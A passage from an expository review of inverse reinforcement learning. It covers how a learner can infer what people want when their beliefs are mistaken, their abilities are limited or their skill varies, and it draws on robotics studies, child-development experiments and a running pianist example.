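On average, learning the bias was better than assuming a fixed one. The gain over the softmax assumption was about 10 points with known rewards and 7 without. But using a neural network lowered scores. For the perfect demonstrator, an exact calculation scored 98%, compared with 87 to 89% for the networks that learned. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the bias was much smaller than the loss from planning with a network, though better networks could change that.

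When the demonstrator was overconfident but not noisy, the exact calculation scored 98% even though it ignored the demonstrator's false beliefs. A planner could do well in these grids by going to the most valuable square and staying there, and an overconfident demonstrator usually revealed which square that was. The drop to 9% came from the noise, since a noisy demonstrator with accurate beliefs produced the same score. So this test shows little about how much harm false beliefs can do when the size of a reward matters, as it does for the pianists.

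Shah and colleagues also tested a version without the initial training in perfect planning. Its inferred rewards were almost worthless, scoring about 3%. But for the perfect demonstrator, it predicted actions in new grids better than the version with the training, by 72% to 64%. A researcher who chose between the two by their predictions would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing useful about what the demonstrator wanted.

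### Demonstrators who are still learning

Most of these methods assume that a person's beliefs stay the same while the learner watches. Giles and Chan (2020) found in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* that changes in a person's beliefs can be a useful source of information.

In the simplest example, a person presses one of two buttons, and each is equally likely to give an apple or a banana. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so an observer can't infer from her choices which fruit she likes. A newcomer who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples, and one who switches probably prefers bananas.

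The same reasoning can separate the two pianists. Suppose each bases her confidence on ten past attempts at the hard piece. The doubtful pianist succeeded in three of them and the lukewarm one in eight. Each now plays it once more and counts the result as an eleventh attempt:

| | Before | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful pianist (success worth 10) | plays it 27% of the time | 41% | 22% |
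| Lukewarm pianist (success worth 3.75) | plays it 27% of the time | 28% | 22% |

After a success, each pianist's believed chance of succeeding is one eleventh higher than it would be after a failure, so the piece's score is u / 11 higher. For the doubtful pianist, that difference is 0.91, and multiplying by 11 gives u = 10. This calculation doesn't require the learner to have her initial confidence, but it does require how quickly her confidence changes. If the learner assumed that she was judging from only four earlier attempts, it would multiply by 5 and conclude that success is worth 4.5.

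Giles and Chan tested a more general version of this with simulated demonstrators who learned by trial and error. They constructed four rewards that would all lead an expert to behave the same way, so watching an expert could not help the learner choose between them. After watching a fairly reliable novice for up to 500 rounds, however, the learner became almost certain of the right one. In a more ordinary grid, novices were more informative than experts when both made noisy choices, but less informative when both chose reliably.

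The learner made poor inferences when it ignored the fact that the demonstrator was learning too. It began by giving each of the grid's 25 possible rewards a probability of 4%. After watching a novice for 181 rounds on the assumption that she was an expert, it gave the true reward a probability barely above 4%. When it modelled her as learning but was wrong about exactly how, it usually did much better. Its inferences were worst in the early rounds, which supports the common approach of letting people practise before recording their behaviour. But practice also removes the changes in behaviour that could have revealed what they want.

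### Recent tests of whether beliefs matter

The methods above assume that people's beliefs about the effects of actions influence how they teach machines. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this assumption in a randomised experiment with 211 people, most of them undergraduates. Participants helped plan a route for a character called Elfie across a landscape full of cliffs to a cookie. The researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the edges. The participants never saw Elfie walk, so they could not check what they had been told.

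Everyone had the same goal, but the instructions changed how likely people thought Elfie was to slip, and these beliefs predicted the routes they favoured. The pattern held whether participants compared two routes, corrected a route or blocked one with obstacles, and whether the pictures showed grass or ice. A learner that assumed everyone knew the ground was stable would conclude that the worried participants preferred longer routes. Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. To reduce this risk, Shaheen and colleagues described the ground without telling people which routes to choose.

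Another recent result, from research on systems that infer people's mental states from their behaviour ("machine theory of mind"), seems to suggest the opposite. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained a neural network to predict where simulated pedestrians were going. One part of the network estimated which of 24 places each pedestrian preferred, and another estimated which places the pedestrian believed were open. Removing the preference part made the predictions much worse, but removing the belief part changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

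This doesn't show that beliefs are unimportant, because the pedestrians had few false beliefs and the network was bad at finding them. Every place was open, and no pedestrian mistook more than five for closed. On a scale where 100% means finding every such belief with no false alarms, the network scored 33%. Doering and colleagues also told the network that a pedestrian believed their actual destination was closed. Pedestrians in the simulation never set out for a place they believed was closed, so the predicted probability of going there should have fallen to zero. Halfway through a walk, it fell by only 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points on average.

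A model can also predict behaviour well and still be wrong about what people want, so how accurately it predicts destinations doesn't show whether a learner needs to know people's beliefs.

### Beliefs about oneself

In principle, researchers could adapt all of these methods to estimate people's beliefs about their own ability. The closest tests used simulated people. Shah and colleagues' overconfident demonstrators misjudged whether their own moves would work, and some of the people in Hong and colleagues' grids underestimated their risk of slipping. The real participants in these studies mostly judged other things, such as what a robot could do or whether Elfie would slip. The Lunar Lander players came closest to judging themselves, since landing depended on their own skill, but the method could represent their mistakes only as misunderstandings of the game.

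None of these studies asked real people how likely they were to succeed and compared the answers with beliefs inferred from their behaviour. The economists in Lausanne made that comparison, and the stated and inferred beliefs agreed only loosely.

Beliefs about oneself may also be harder to carry over from one task to another. A button does the same thing whatever the player is trying to achieve, so a learner can reasonably assume that the player's beliefs about it stay the same. Confidence is less stable, as the experiments on overconfidence found. The pianist who put her chance of success at 30% in exams might put it at 20% in front of a festival audience. If she still plays the hard piece half the time there, success must be worth 20 to her, but a learner that uses the 30% from her exams will infer 13.3.

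Her exam choices may also mislead the learner about how confident she is in exams. If she avoids the hard piece partly because failing would damage her opinion of herself, she cares about more than marks. In that case, the learner will mistake some of her fear of failing for a lack of confidence, and then overestimate how much she values success at the festival.

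## How can a learner tell "could not" from "did not want to"?

The doubtful pianist sometimes attempts the hard piece, but many people never attempt the thing a learner is curious about, or they produce something worse than they intended. The learner then has to decide whether they couldn't do better or didn't want to. People make this judgement about one another all the time, and even young children are good at it.

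### Costs and rewards

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people explain each other's actions with a simple theory of choice:

utility of a plan = reward from its outcome − cost of carrying it out

On this theory, others choose the plan with the highest utility, and do nothing if every plan's utility is negative. A plan's reward depends on what the person wants, while its cost depends on both the situation and the person's competence. For example, a high shelf is a bigger obstacle to a poor climber. The theory is naïve in that it describes how ordinary people think others decide, which may not be how they do.

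An action is stronger evidence of desire when it is difficult. Someone who climbs to the top shelf for an orange must want it a lot, while someone who takes one from the counter may want it only slightly. Refusals are more informative when the action would have been easy, because a person who ignores an orange on the counter probably doesn't want it, but a person who ignores one on the top shelf may want it and be unable to climb.

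*Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action* (2015) tested whether five-year-olds reason this way. In one experiment, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, but chose cookies when the cookies were closer. It had picked each treat once, yet children inferred that it preferred crackers. In another, one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and a second liked both equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one. Both puppets took cookies, and neither tried to climb. When the experimenters asked which puppet couldn't climb, children chose the one that preferred crackers, the only puppet that had passed up a treat they knew it liked more.

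Babies seem to make a simpler version of this inference. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed 80 infants a cartoon character that approached two companions. The character jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one to reach the first companion, and jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one to reach the second. If the three barriers take 1, 3 and 5 units of effort to jump, reaching the first companion is worth between 1 and 3 units to the character, and reaching the second is worth between 3 and 5.

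The infants then saw the character choose between the companions on level ground. Across this experiment and two others, which used ramps and gaps instead of barriers, they looked for an average of 27.0 seconds when it chose the first companion and 21.6 seconds when it chose the second. Psychologists interpret longer looking as surprise, so the infants apparently expected it to choose the second. The character had approached each companion once and refused each once, so they couldn't have worked this out by counting. They could infer what it wanted only from the differences in the effort required. The same character also did all the jumping, so the infants didn't have to allow for differences in ability.

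Doubt about success works differently from effort, however. Suppose a third pianist is certain that she can play the hard piece and values success at 10, but finds playing it so exhausting that we subtract 7 for effort. The piece then scores 3, so she plays it 27% of the time, exactly like the doubtful pianist. A prize that adds 2 to the value of success raises the score to 5, and she now plays the piece 73% of the time, compared with 40% for the doubtful pianist. The prize changes her choices more because doubt reduces the value of the prize and effort does not. Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants weigh risk against reward as they weigh physical effort.

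Adults can also get these judgements wrong. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people may assume too readily that a task is as hard for others as it is for them, and so mistake someone who found helping hard for someone who didn't want to help. Robots that learn from demonstrations can make the same mistake.

### What else could the user have done?

The user of the assistive robot arm wants to keep the coffee in the cup, but can't avoid spilling three quarters of it. In Jonnavittula and Losey's analysis, the robot interprets this by applying the softmax rule to its estimate of the user's choice set, a list of what the user could have done:

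P(demonstration | reward) = exp(r(demonstration) / τ) / Σ exp(r(alternative) / τ)

The sum covers the whole list, including the demonstration. Adding an alternative that scores highly under a given reward makes the demonstration less probable under that reward.

The table adds two more lists to the two in the earlier example, under the same assumptions.

| Results the robot thinks were possible | Probability of spilling three quarters, if the user wants the coffee kept | Probability of spilling three quarters, if the user wants it spilled | Robot's final probability that the user wants it spilled |
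|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from a full cup to an empty one | 3% | 23% | 88% |
| Three quarters or all of it spilled (the truth) | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| Only what the user did | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Anything except an empty cup | 3% | 64% | 95% |

Repeating the demonstration makes a wrong list more harmful. After three identical demonstrations, a robot with the first list, which includes everything its body can do, is 99.8% sure that the user wants the coffee spilled, while a robot with the correct list puts the probability at 5%. Standard IRL usually uses the first list and looks for the reward that best explains the user's behaviour as a free choice, so the robot learns to spill the coffee.

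### Is it better to overestimate or underestimate people?

A robot will rarely know a user's exact limits, so Jonnavittula and Losey asked whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate what the user can do. Their analysis assumes that the user always makes the best available choice. They found that, compared with a robot that knows exactly which choices the user has, one that overestimates the user becomes too confident about what the user wants, while one that underestimates the user remains too uncertain.

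In the worst case, overestimating the user makes the robot certain of the wrong reward. If its list of options includes one better than the user could manage, the robot will rule out the true reward, because someone with that reward would have chosen the better option. It may then settle on another reward that fits the demonstration perfectly, such as a reward for exactly a quarter of a cup.

Underestimating the user can't have this effect. The user's best option is still the best in any shorter list that includes it, so the robot never rules out the true reward. At worst, the list contains only the demonstration, as in the third row of the table, and the robot learns nothing.

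This guarantee depends on the user choosing perfectly. Suppose a user can produce any result and wants to empty the cup, but chooses with softmax noise. About 23% of the time, they will leave a quarter of the coffee behind. When that happens, a robot that accounts for everything the user could have done will correctly put the probability that they want the coffee spilled at 88%. A robot that compares the result only with an empty cup will put it at 27%. A robot can therefore infer the wrong goal if it underestimates what a user can do and the user's choices are noisy.

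*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studied both kinds of mistake in simulation. Its example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

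In the experiments, a simulated person chose the best route available to them across a grid containing lava, and a robot inferred the person's reward from that route. The researchers measured the robot's regret, which is how much less of the person's true reward it then earned than it would have if it had known the person's real options. Regret is negative when being wrong about those options helped the robot earn more.

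| The robot's mistake | Could the person have taken the best route? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Omits some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

The first two results mirror each other because, when the person would choose the same route from either list, swapping the person's real list with the robot's turns one mistake into the other and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues proved that if both versions are equally likely, the average regret is zero.

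The last mistake is the most dangerous because the person's route may be the worst on the robot's list, which leads the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants. In one example, the person chose the less bad of two long routes through lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot concluded that the person liked lava and long walks. The final row of the table for the coffee example shows the same effect. When the robot doesn't account for the user's option to empty the cup, it becomes more confident that the user wanted to spill the coffee.

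These averages come from only 24 runs each and vary widely. The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, and much of the 2.06 average comes from a few runs with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. The researchers generated most of the choice sets at random, so the figures don't show how often each mistake would occur with real people.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list of options, which makes the helpful mistake in the second row more likely and the disastrous one in the last row less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend a short list. The better choice depends mainly on the people the robot will learn from. A longer list gives the robot more rejected options to learn from if those people could have done the best thing, but it makes their limits look like wants if they couldn't. People who use assistive arms often have physical limitations, so a short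 list seems better for them. But even a short list should include results worse than the demonstration, because the robot needs these to recognise that the user was trying to do well.

### Inventing simpler alternatives

The robot is unlikely to find those worse results by waiting for the user to produce them, because users are trying to teach the robot and so avoid bad demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey consider a user who can either tilt the cup or flip it over. If the two results differ in value by one point and the temperature is 0.2, there is at most a 29% chance that the user will flip the cup at least once in 50 demonstrations.

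Their robot instead invents alternatives by altering what the user did, in three ways:

- It adds small random changes to the path, like those caused by pushing the joystick slightly the wrong way.
- It looks for a similar path that needs less joystick input, as if the user had paid less attention.
- It looks for a similar path on which the joystick position changes as little as possible, since making many quick adjustments is hard.

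For the last two, the robot balances closeness to the original path against simplicity, and the designer has to choose how much weight to give each. The robot then assumes that the user could have produced only these paths or the ones they demonstrated. In the coffee task, the simpler paths spill more than the user did, so the robot infers that the user was trying to keep the cup upright, and learns to keep it more upright than the user could.

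Jonnavittula and Losey tested this with simulated users in four tasks, each with a different limitation. One user steered towards a goal but could see lava only when it was close. Two others, one balancing a pole and one landing a spacecraft, could change their controls only occasionally, to imitate human reaction times. The fourth guided three cars through an obstacle course but could control only one at a time. The robot with invented alternatives inferred what these users wanted, even though their demonstrations were imperfect. A robot that assumed the users could do anything was overconfident, as the theory predicts.

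The researchers also ran a study with ten students, who used a two-axis joystick to control an arm with seven joints. In one task, the students had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, which required rotating the arm, but the joystick could only change the position of its hand. In another, they had to stack a marker while the researchers added random movements to the arm. The third was the coffee task, in which moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. Each student gave three to five demonstrations of each task.

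The robot that assumed the students could do anything learned to reproduce their flawed demonstrations. Adding random changes alone did not help enough, but adding the simpler paths as well brought the robot's behaviour close to what the students had intended. The students also rated the robot that used both significantly higher than the others.

All the students were trying to do something that the researchers had made difficult, so the study couldn't test whether the method mistakes deliberate actions for failed attempts. For example, a skilled user might tilt the cup on purpose to pour some coffee into a second cup. If the robot compares this only with clumsier movements that spill more, it may "correct" the tilt and not pour. The method assumes people meant to do better than they did, which helps those who are struggling but can misrepresent those who acted as they intended.

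### Reaching the right goal by a slow route

Sometimes a person's limits affect only how they reach a goal. A joystick that moves a robot one joint at a time may let someone pick up a block, but only slowly and in stages. *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for a robot to learn the goal from such a demonstration without learning to be slow.

The method rewards the robot for the situations it reaches and ignores which actions the demonstrator used. A neural network learns to score each situation by how close it is to the goal. The last situation in a demonstration scores 1, and each earlier one scores a fixed fraction of the next one's score. With a fraction of 0.9, a situation ten steps from the end scores 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. At each step, the robot's reward is the increase in this score.

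An earlier version of this approach trained the network to give scores near zero to situations from the robot's own attempts. This discouraged shortcuts, which pass through situations that the demonstrator never encountered. Li and colleagues therefore estimate scores for some of these situations. They run the network several times with random parts switched off, and treat a score as reliable if it varies no more than the scores of demonstrated situations do. When the robot's own path connects two situations with reliable scores, the method fills in the scores between them.

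Suppose a demonstrator who can't move diagonally takes ten steps from one corner of a grid to the opposite one, and the robot finds a diagonal path that takes five. Both corners have reliable scores, the first for being ten steps from the goal and the second for being at the goal. The method spreads this difference evenly along the diagonal, so the four places in between count as eight, six, four and two steps away, with scores of 0.43, 0.53, 0.66 and 0.81. Each diagonal step now counts as about twice as much progress as a demonstrated one, so the robot learns to take the shortcut. Early in training, the method still gives most of these places a score of zero, and it relies more on the estimates as training continues.

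In a test with a similar grid, only this method found the diagonal. Li and colleagues also used it to teach a real robot arm to pick up an object, from demonstrations given with a joystick that controlled one axis at a time. A robot that copied the demonstrator's actions took 100 seconds, while one trained with this method took 12.

The method assumes that the demonstrator reaches the correct goal and does as well as their limits allow. The coffee user breaks the first assumption by delivering a cup that is three quarters empty. If the robot's view of the situation includes the amount of coffee, it will treat a mostly empty cup as the goal and learn to deliver one faster. The method also fails for someone who never attempts their goal. If the doubtful pianist lost all hope and played only the easy piece, a machine that learned from her would treat finishing that piece as her goal, because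 nothing in her recitals would point to the hard one. Finally, the method needs tasks with a clear end, so it wouldn't suit someone who wants to keep a room tidy.

### Working out someone's limits when the goal is known

A learner that already knows the goal can infer an agent's limits instead. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with two simulated robots that carry an object together. One has a hidden fault, such as a joint that can't turn past a certain angle. A helper robot watches the pair, then replaces the healthy robot on a new task.

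If the faulty robot never turns a joint very far, it may be unable to, or the task may not require it. The helper can learn more by also watching the faulty robot's healthy partner, which often has to compensate for a fault that is hard to see in the faulty robot's own movements. Similarly, if one of two people carrying a sofa takes an awkward route round a corner, the other may have a bad shoulder, even if the sofa arrives without trouble.

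The helper considers a list of possible faults, 2,665 of them in the simplest setting. For each fault, it calculates how probable both robots' movements would be if that fault were real. It assumes that each robot is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones, and that each expects the other to do the same. The faults that best predict the robots' joint behaviour become the most probable. Exact calculations would take too long in the two more complicated settings, so neural networks approximate them.

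In a setting with two fixed arms, the helper's error after eight demonstrations was 0.019 on a scale where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.043 when it considered only the faulty robot's movements. The helpers then had to carry objects around obstacles that had not been there before:

| | Simple rod | Two fixed arms | Two arms on moving bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper ignores the fault | 52% success | 0% | 26% |
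| Helper infers the fault | 93% | 85% | 63% |
| Helper knows the fault | 96% | 89% | 70% |

Inferring the fault was therefore almost as good as knowing it, at least in these simulations. But the final tests covered only three faults in each setting, and the helper knew the goal, how the robots chose their actions, how the objects moved and which faults were possible. A helper working with a person would usually be uncertain about all of these things.

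Limits of this kind come from a person's body rather than the task, so a learner could estimate them on tasks with known goals, then use them to determine which actions the person can choose from on tasks with unknown goals. This would resemble the two-step method that Reddy and colleagues used for false beliefs about controls. Ye and colleagues didn't try this, and they knew the goals of both their original and new tasks.

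### What people think they can do

Even a perfect account of someone's physical limits may give the wrong choice set, because people choose among the options they think they have. The shopper could have bought the cheaper peanuts, but the robot wrongly assumed that she had considered and rejected them.

Small children seem to understand part of this. In *Children understand that agents maximize expected utilities*, Jara-Ettinger, Floyd and colleagues showed four- and five-year-olds two puppets that both chose a tomato over corn. The tomato was at the top of a long flight of stairs, which only one puppet knew about. When asked which puppet really liked tomatoes, 14 of 16 children picked the one that knew. The other puppet didn't expect the climb when it chose, so its choice was weaker evidence of what it liked.

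To check that children weren't just choosing the puppet that had looked behind the doors, the experimenters also moved the stairs to the corn's side. Only nine of 16 children then chose that puppet, though the difference between the two versions could be due to chance (p = 0.11). In another experiment, two puppets chose between identical tomatoes, one of which required a climb. Fourteen of 16 children correctly identified the puppet that chose the climb as the one that hadn't known about the stairs.

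A robot can misread a user by considering options the user doesn't know about. Suppose the coffee arm has a button that keeps the cup level, but the user has never heard of it. The user could keep the cup full but doesn't believe they can. A robot that considers every result the arm can actually produce will assign an 88% probability to the user wanting the coffee spilled. Jonnavittula and Losey's method avoids this error because it considers only paths similar to or simpler than the one the user took. But it can't distinguish this user from one whose arm has no such button. The first may only need to be told about the button, while the second needs the robot to level the cup.

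Overconfident users create the opposite problem. A user who expects to deliver a full cup but spills most of it didn't choose to spill it. To interpret the attempt, a robot has to consider what the user expected to happen, which requires the methods for inferring mistaken beliefs about actions.

People can also overlook options for reasons unrelated to ability. In another of Freedman and colleagues' simulations, the person considered only routes that ended at a square labelled as the goal, and so walked through lava to get there. The robot assumed the person had considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. That route was the only difference between the robot's list of options and the person's, yet the robot's inferences were poor, with a regret of 0.67.

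Choice sets also treat ability as all or nothing, but people's beliefs about what they can do are usually a matter of degree. The doubtful pianist thinks she has a 30% chance of performing the hard piece successfully. If a learner leaves the piece out of her choice set, the learner can't explain the recitals where she plays it. If the learner includes a successful performance as something she could simply choose, it will conclude that success is worth only 3 to her.

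If a pianist believes she has no chance of playing a piece, a choice set that excludes it describes her better. Offering a prize for success can't reveal whether she wants to play it, because she doesn't expect to win the prize. But a teacher can make the piece easier, for example by offering to play the left-hand part while she plays the right. If she readily accepts, she probably already wanted to play it. If she declines, she may not care for the piece, or she may doubt that she could manage even the right-hand part.

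## How can a learner estimate a demonstrator's skill?

Even a learner that knows what a person could have done has to decide how much each choice shows about what the person wants. An experienced driver who takes a long detour probably has a reason, but a beginner may just have taken a wrong turning. A learner that doesn't know how skilled the driver is has to infer both skill and wants from the same behaviour. Most methods treat skill as the absence of noise, and they measure the noise by the softmax temperature.

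### Estimating preferences and skill together

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues have a robot consider many combinations of preferences and temperature, and update their probabilities after each demonstration:

P(preferences, temperature | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | preferences, temperature) × P(preferences, temperature)

They tested this on simulated people who steered a mobile robot to a destination through zones with rules, such as preferred roads and areas to avoid. Five weights described each person's preferences, one for keeping the route short and four for the zones.

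In the simpler version of the method, the robot checks a fixed list of up to 20 sets of weights, each with six possible temperatures. In the other version, it searches a much larger range. It starts from a random combination of weights and temperature and repeatedly proposes a small change. It always accepts a change to a more probable combination and sometimes accepts a change to a less probable one, so it spends most of its time on the more probable combinations. It then averages the combinations it has visited.

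Estimating both skill and preferences worked much better than assuming one of them. When the robot assumed the wrong skill level, such as by treating a novice as an expert, the behaviour based on its inferred preferences fell short by about a hundred times more than when it estimated both. But the researchers deliberately chose assumptions that were far from the truth, so smaller mistakes might do less harm. Five demonstrations were usually enough to tell whether someone's skill was high, medium or low, while inferring preferences took about 15.

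The fixed list did worse when it didn't include the person's true preferences and temperature. Its shortfall was then about two and a half times that of the wider search, though the list ran four times as fast.

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also used the list method on data from six real people. Each had drawn up rules for a robot in a simulated warehouse and then steered the robot through it once. The method estimated a temperature of about 0.3 for three of them and 0.87 to 1 for the other three. One of the supposed novices took 176 steps and went the wrong way along roads 40 times. The method inferred that this person mostly wanted a short route, and produced a 110-step route with no violations. The researchers didn't know the users' true preferences, so they couldn't check whether this was what the person had wanted.

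Another user had a temperature of 0.87 despite driving about as well as a user with a temperature of 0.3. Their routes were 132 and 130 steps long, and each included 15 wrong-way moves. The method had found two good explanations for the first user's route. The user might be skilled and not care about using the preferred roads, or unskilled and not care about avoiding the restricted areas. One route wasn't enough to tell which was right.

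### Keen novices and half-hearted experts

Suppose we double the doubtful pianist's rewards and temperature, so that success is worth 20 to her, the easy piece is worth 8 and her temperature is 2. She still plays the hard piece 27% of the time, because the softmax rule depends only on rewards divided by temperature. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes the same ambiguity in competitive games, where a very rational player with little at stake behaves exactly like an erratic one with a lot at stake.

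They solve this by assuming that the overall size of the reward is known. The temperature then has a unique value if the observed choices are varied enough to reveal the relative weights and aren't completely random. If the assumed size is twice the true one, the estimated temperature is also doubled, but the estimated relative importance of different goals is still correct.

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues fix the size of each person's weights by making them add up to one. This can confuse skill with enthusiasm. An expert who cares half as much as other people about every part of the task will appear to have twice their real temperature, and may therefore get the same skill rating as an enthusiastic novice.

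A choice with known stakes avoids this problem. Suppose a pianist chooses between two concerts that differ only in their fee, and the higher fee is worth 1 more to her. If she chooses the higher fee 73% of the time, her temperature is 1, and if she chooses it 62% of the time, her temperature is 2. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) generalises this to simulated people with biases. It uses the true reward to find the temperature at which the softmax model best matches a person's behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The learner can then use that temperature in a task where the reward is unknown, if the person is equally reliable in both tasks.

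Many methods still rely on the designer to set the temperature. In the grid experiments of *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), slightly underestimating an expert's rationality seemed better than overestimating it.

Some noise in a person's choices helps the learner. If the doubtful pianist always chose the piece with the higher expected utility, she would play the easy one whether success with the hard one was worth 5 or 12 to her. With a softmax temperature of 1, she would play the hard piece 8% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases a softmax chooser's behaviour identifies the reward completely, even though a perfectly rational person's behaviour would reveal nothing about it.

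*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that knowing the temperature, the discount factor, and the effects of actions still doesn't let a learner detect reward shaping, or a shift of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leaves the average unchanged.

### Learning from people of mixed skill

Large collections of demonstrations usually come from many people. If they share a goal, differences between them can help the learner to separate good choices from mistakes. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, keep track of who gave each demonstration and estimate one best policy together with everyone's skill:

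P(action) = ρ × (probability under the best policy) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions)

Here ρ is the person's skill, from 0 for someone who acts at random to 1 for an expert. A person with a skill of 0.8 who has five possible actions takes the best one 84% of the time. The method can also let ρ vary with the situation, so it can represent someone who is good at washing dishes but bad at vacuuming.

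In one simulation, nine of ten demonstrators acted almost entirely at random, and one nearly always followed a good policy for avoiding obstacles. The method scored 0.91 out of a maximum of about 1, compared with 0.18 for a program that copied everyone equally. In another simulation, each of three demonstrators was expert at a different task and followed the best policy only 1% of the time on the other two. By combining their strengths, the method scored 0.70, while the best demonstrator scored 0.44.

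The gains were smaller with real people. Six operators of varying ability steered a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Across seven mixtures of their demonstrations, Beliaev and colleagues' method had an average success rate of 66.4%, compared with 61.6% for a strong copying method. Both methods reached 78% when they used everyone's demonstrations.

The method also ranked five groups of chess players in the right order of strength from their endgames, without being given the rules of chess. Its skill estimates ranged only from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest.

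This approach learns what to do without inferring a reward. It also assumes that mistakes are random. If every player in a collection reliably made the same bad move, the method would treat that move as part of the best policy.

### Giving each person a bias

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, extend the idea to IRL and allow for consistent mistakes. They assume that everyone shares a true reward r, but that person i acts on a distorted version of it:

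reward that person i acts on = r + εᵢ

Each person in this model also has a precision, the inverse of temperature, which describes how tightly their choices cluster, while ε describes how far off target the person is. An archer whose arrows all land close together to the left of the target is precise but inaccurate.

The learner repeatedly compares what each person did with what the model predicts. It adjusts the shared reward to fit everyone, giving more weight to precise people, and adjusts each person's bias to fit that person alone. If the model predicts that someone would earn more of their estimated reward than they did, the learner lowers its estimate of their precision.

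The demonstrators' behaviour doesn't determine how much of the reward is shared. The learner could set the shared reward r to zero and explain everyone's behaviour by their biases. To prevent this, Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise the squared size of the biases in most of their experiments. They don't guarantee that the method will find the true reward.

Suppose five pianists all value success with a hard piece at 10 and would succeed 90% of the time. Four of them know this, but the fifth thinks her chance is 30%. A learner that assumes their beliefs are accurate will infer that the first four value success at 10 and the fifth at 3.33. If the learner then explains these differences as individual biases around a shared value, and keeps the sum of the squared biases as small as possible, it will estimate the shared value as the average, 8.67. If four of the five pianists thought their chance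 was 30%, the estimate would fall to 4.67. The method can therefore correct for a mistake that few people make, but when most people make the same mistake, it treats the effect as part of what they want.

In simulated grids with five demonstrators each, the method's policies earned 30.3% more on average than those from standard IRL. On Lunar Lander, when the simulated pilots were both imprecise and biased, the method scored 28% higher than the best pilot. The same algorithm without the estimates of skill and bias scored 32% lower than the best pilot. When all the pilots were good, the estimates made almost no difference.

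Beliaev and Pedarsani also combined recordings of a trained program and of people playing two Atari games. Their method scored 17% higher than the algorithm without skill estimates and 41% higher than the earlier copying method. We can learn little about human skill from this, because the people had scored higher than the program, and their recordings were hard to learn from mainly because the colours and timing were different. Except on the grids, the researchers measured only how well the method performed, not whether it had inferred the right reward.

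### Outdoing the demonstrator

Ranking methods are another way to outperform the demonstrator. In 2019, Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX, which learns from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. It looks for a reward that gives better demonstrations higher totals, then trains a program to maximise that reward. The program may then outperform the best demonstration. Their next method, D-REX (2020), creates the ranking automatically. It copies the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the copy, and assumes that noisier behaviour is worse. Self-supervised reward regression, by Letian Chen and colleagues (2021), also adds noise but estimates how quickly performance falls as the noise increases.

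D-REX's assumption suits a clumsy demonstrator who is pursuing the right goal. It fails for a capable pianist who always plays easy pieces because she doubts herself. Adding noise to a learned copy of her behavior would make the copy play some hard pieces, and D-REX would rank playing them as worse.

### Ruling out rewards

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim and colleagues ask the designer only for a limit on how far each person may fall short of the best possible behaviour, not for a model of how mistakes arise. The learner keeps every reward consistent with all of these limits. Researchers call these rewards the feasible reward set.

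Suppose two pianists would each succeed at the hard piece 90% of the time and place the same value u on success. One always plays the easy piece, worth 4, and the designer says that she falls at most 5 units short of the best choice. The hard piece can be worth at most 9 on average, so u is at most 10. The other always plays the hard piece and falls at most 1 unit short, so u is at least 3.33. Together, their choices put u between 3.33 and 10.

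Adding another demonstrator can narrow the set of possible rewards but never widen it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can shrink to the right rewards even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrators' limits together rule out enough wrong rewards. They also give examples in which methods based on individual temperatures or rankings remain wrong by a fixed amount.

They tested this on simulated people in a grid with 20 portals, each leading to another square. Each person knew about one portal and moved as if the others did not exist, so their mistakes came from consistent ignorance, not noise. As the number of people rose from one to 20, the error in the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The error barely changed with a method based on softmax noise, going from 0.564 to 0.550. That method used the same fixed temperature for everyone, so the test doesn't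 show how well a method with individual biases would have done.

Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model on demonstrations from five simulated people, each of whom knew how to use only one of five arithmetic tools. The model scored a correct answer higher than a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the softmax method.

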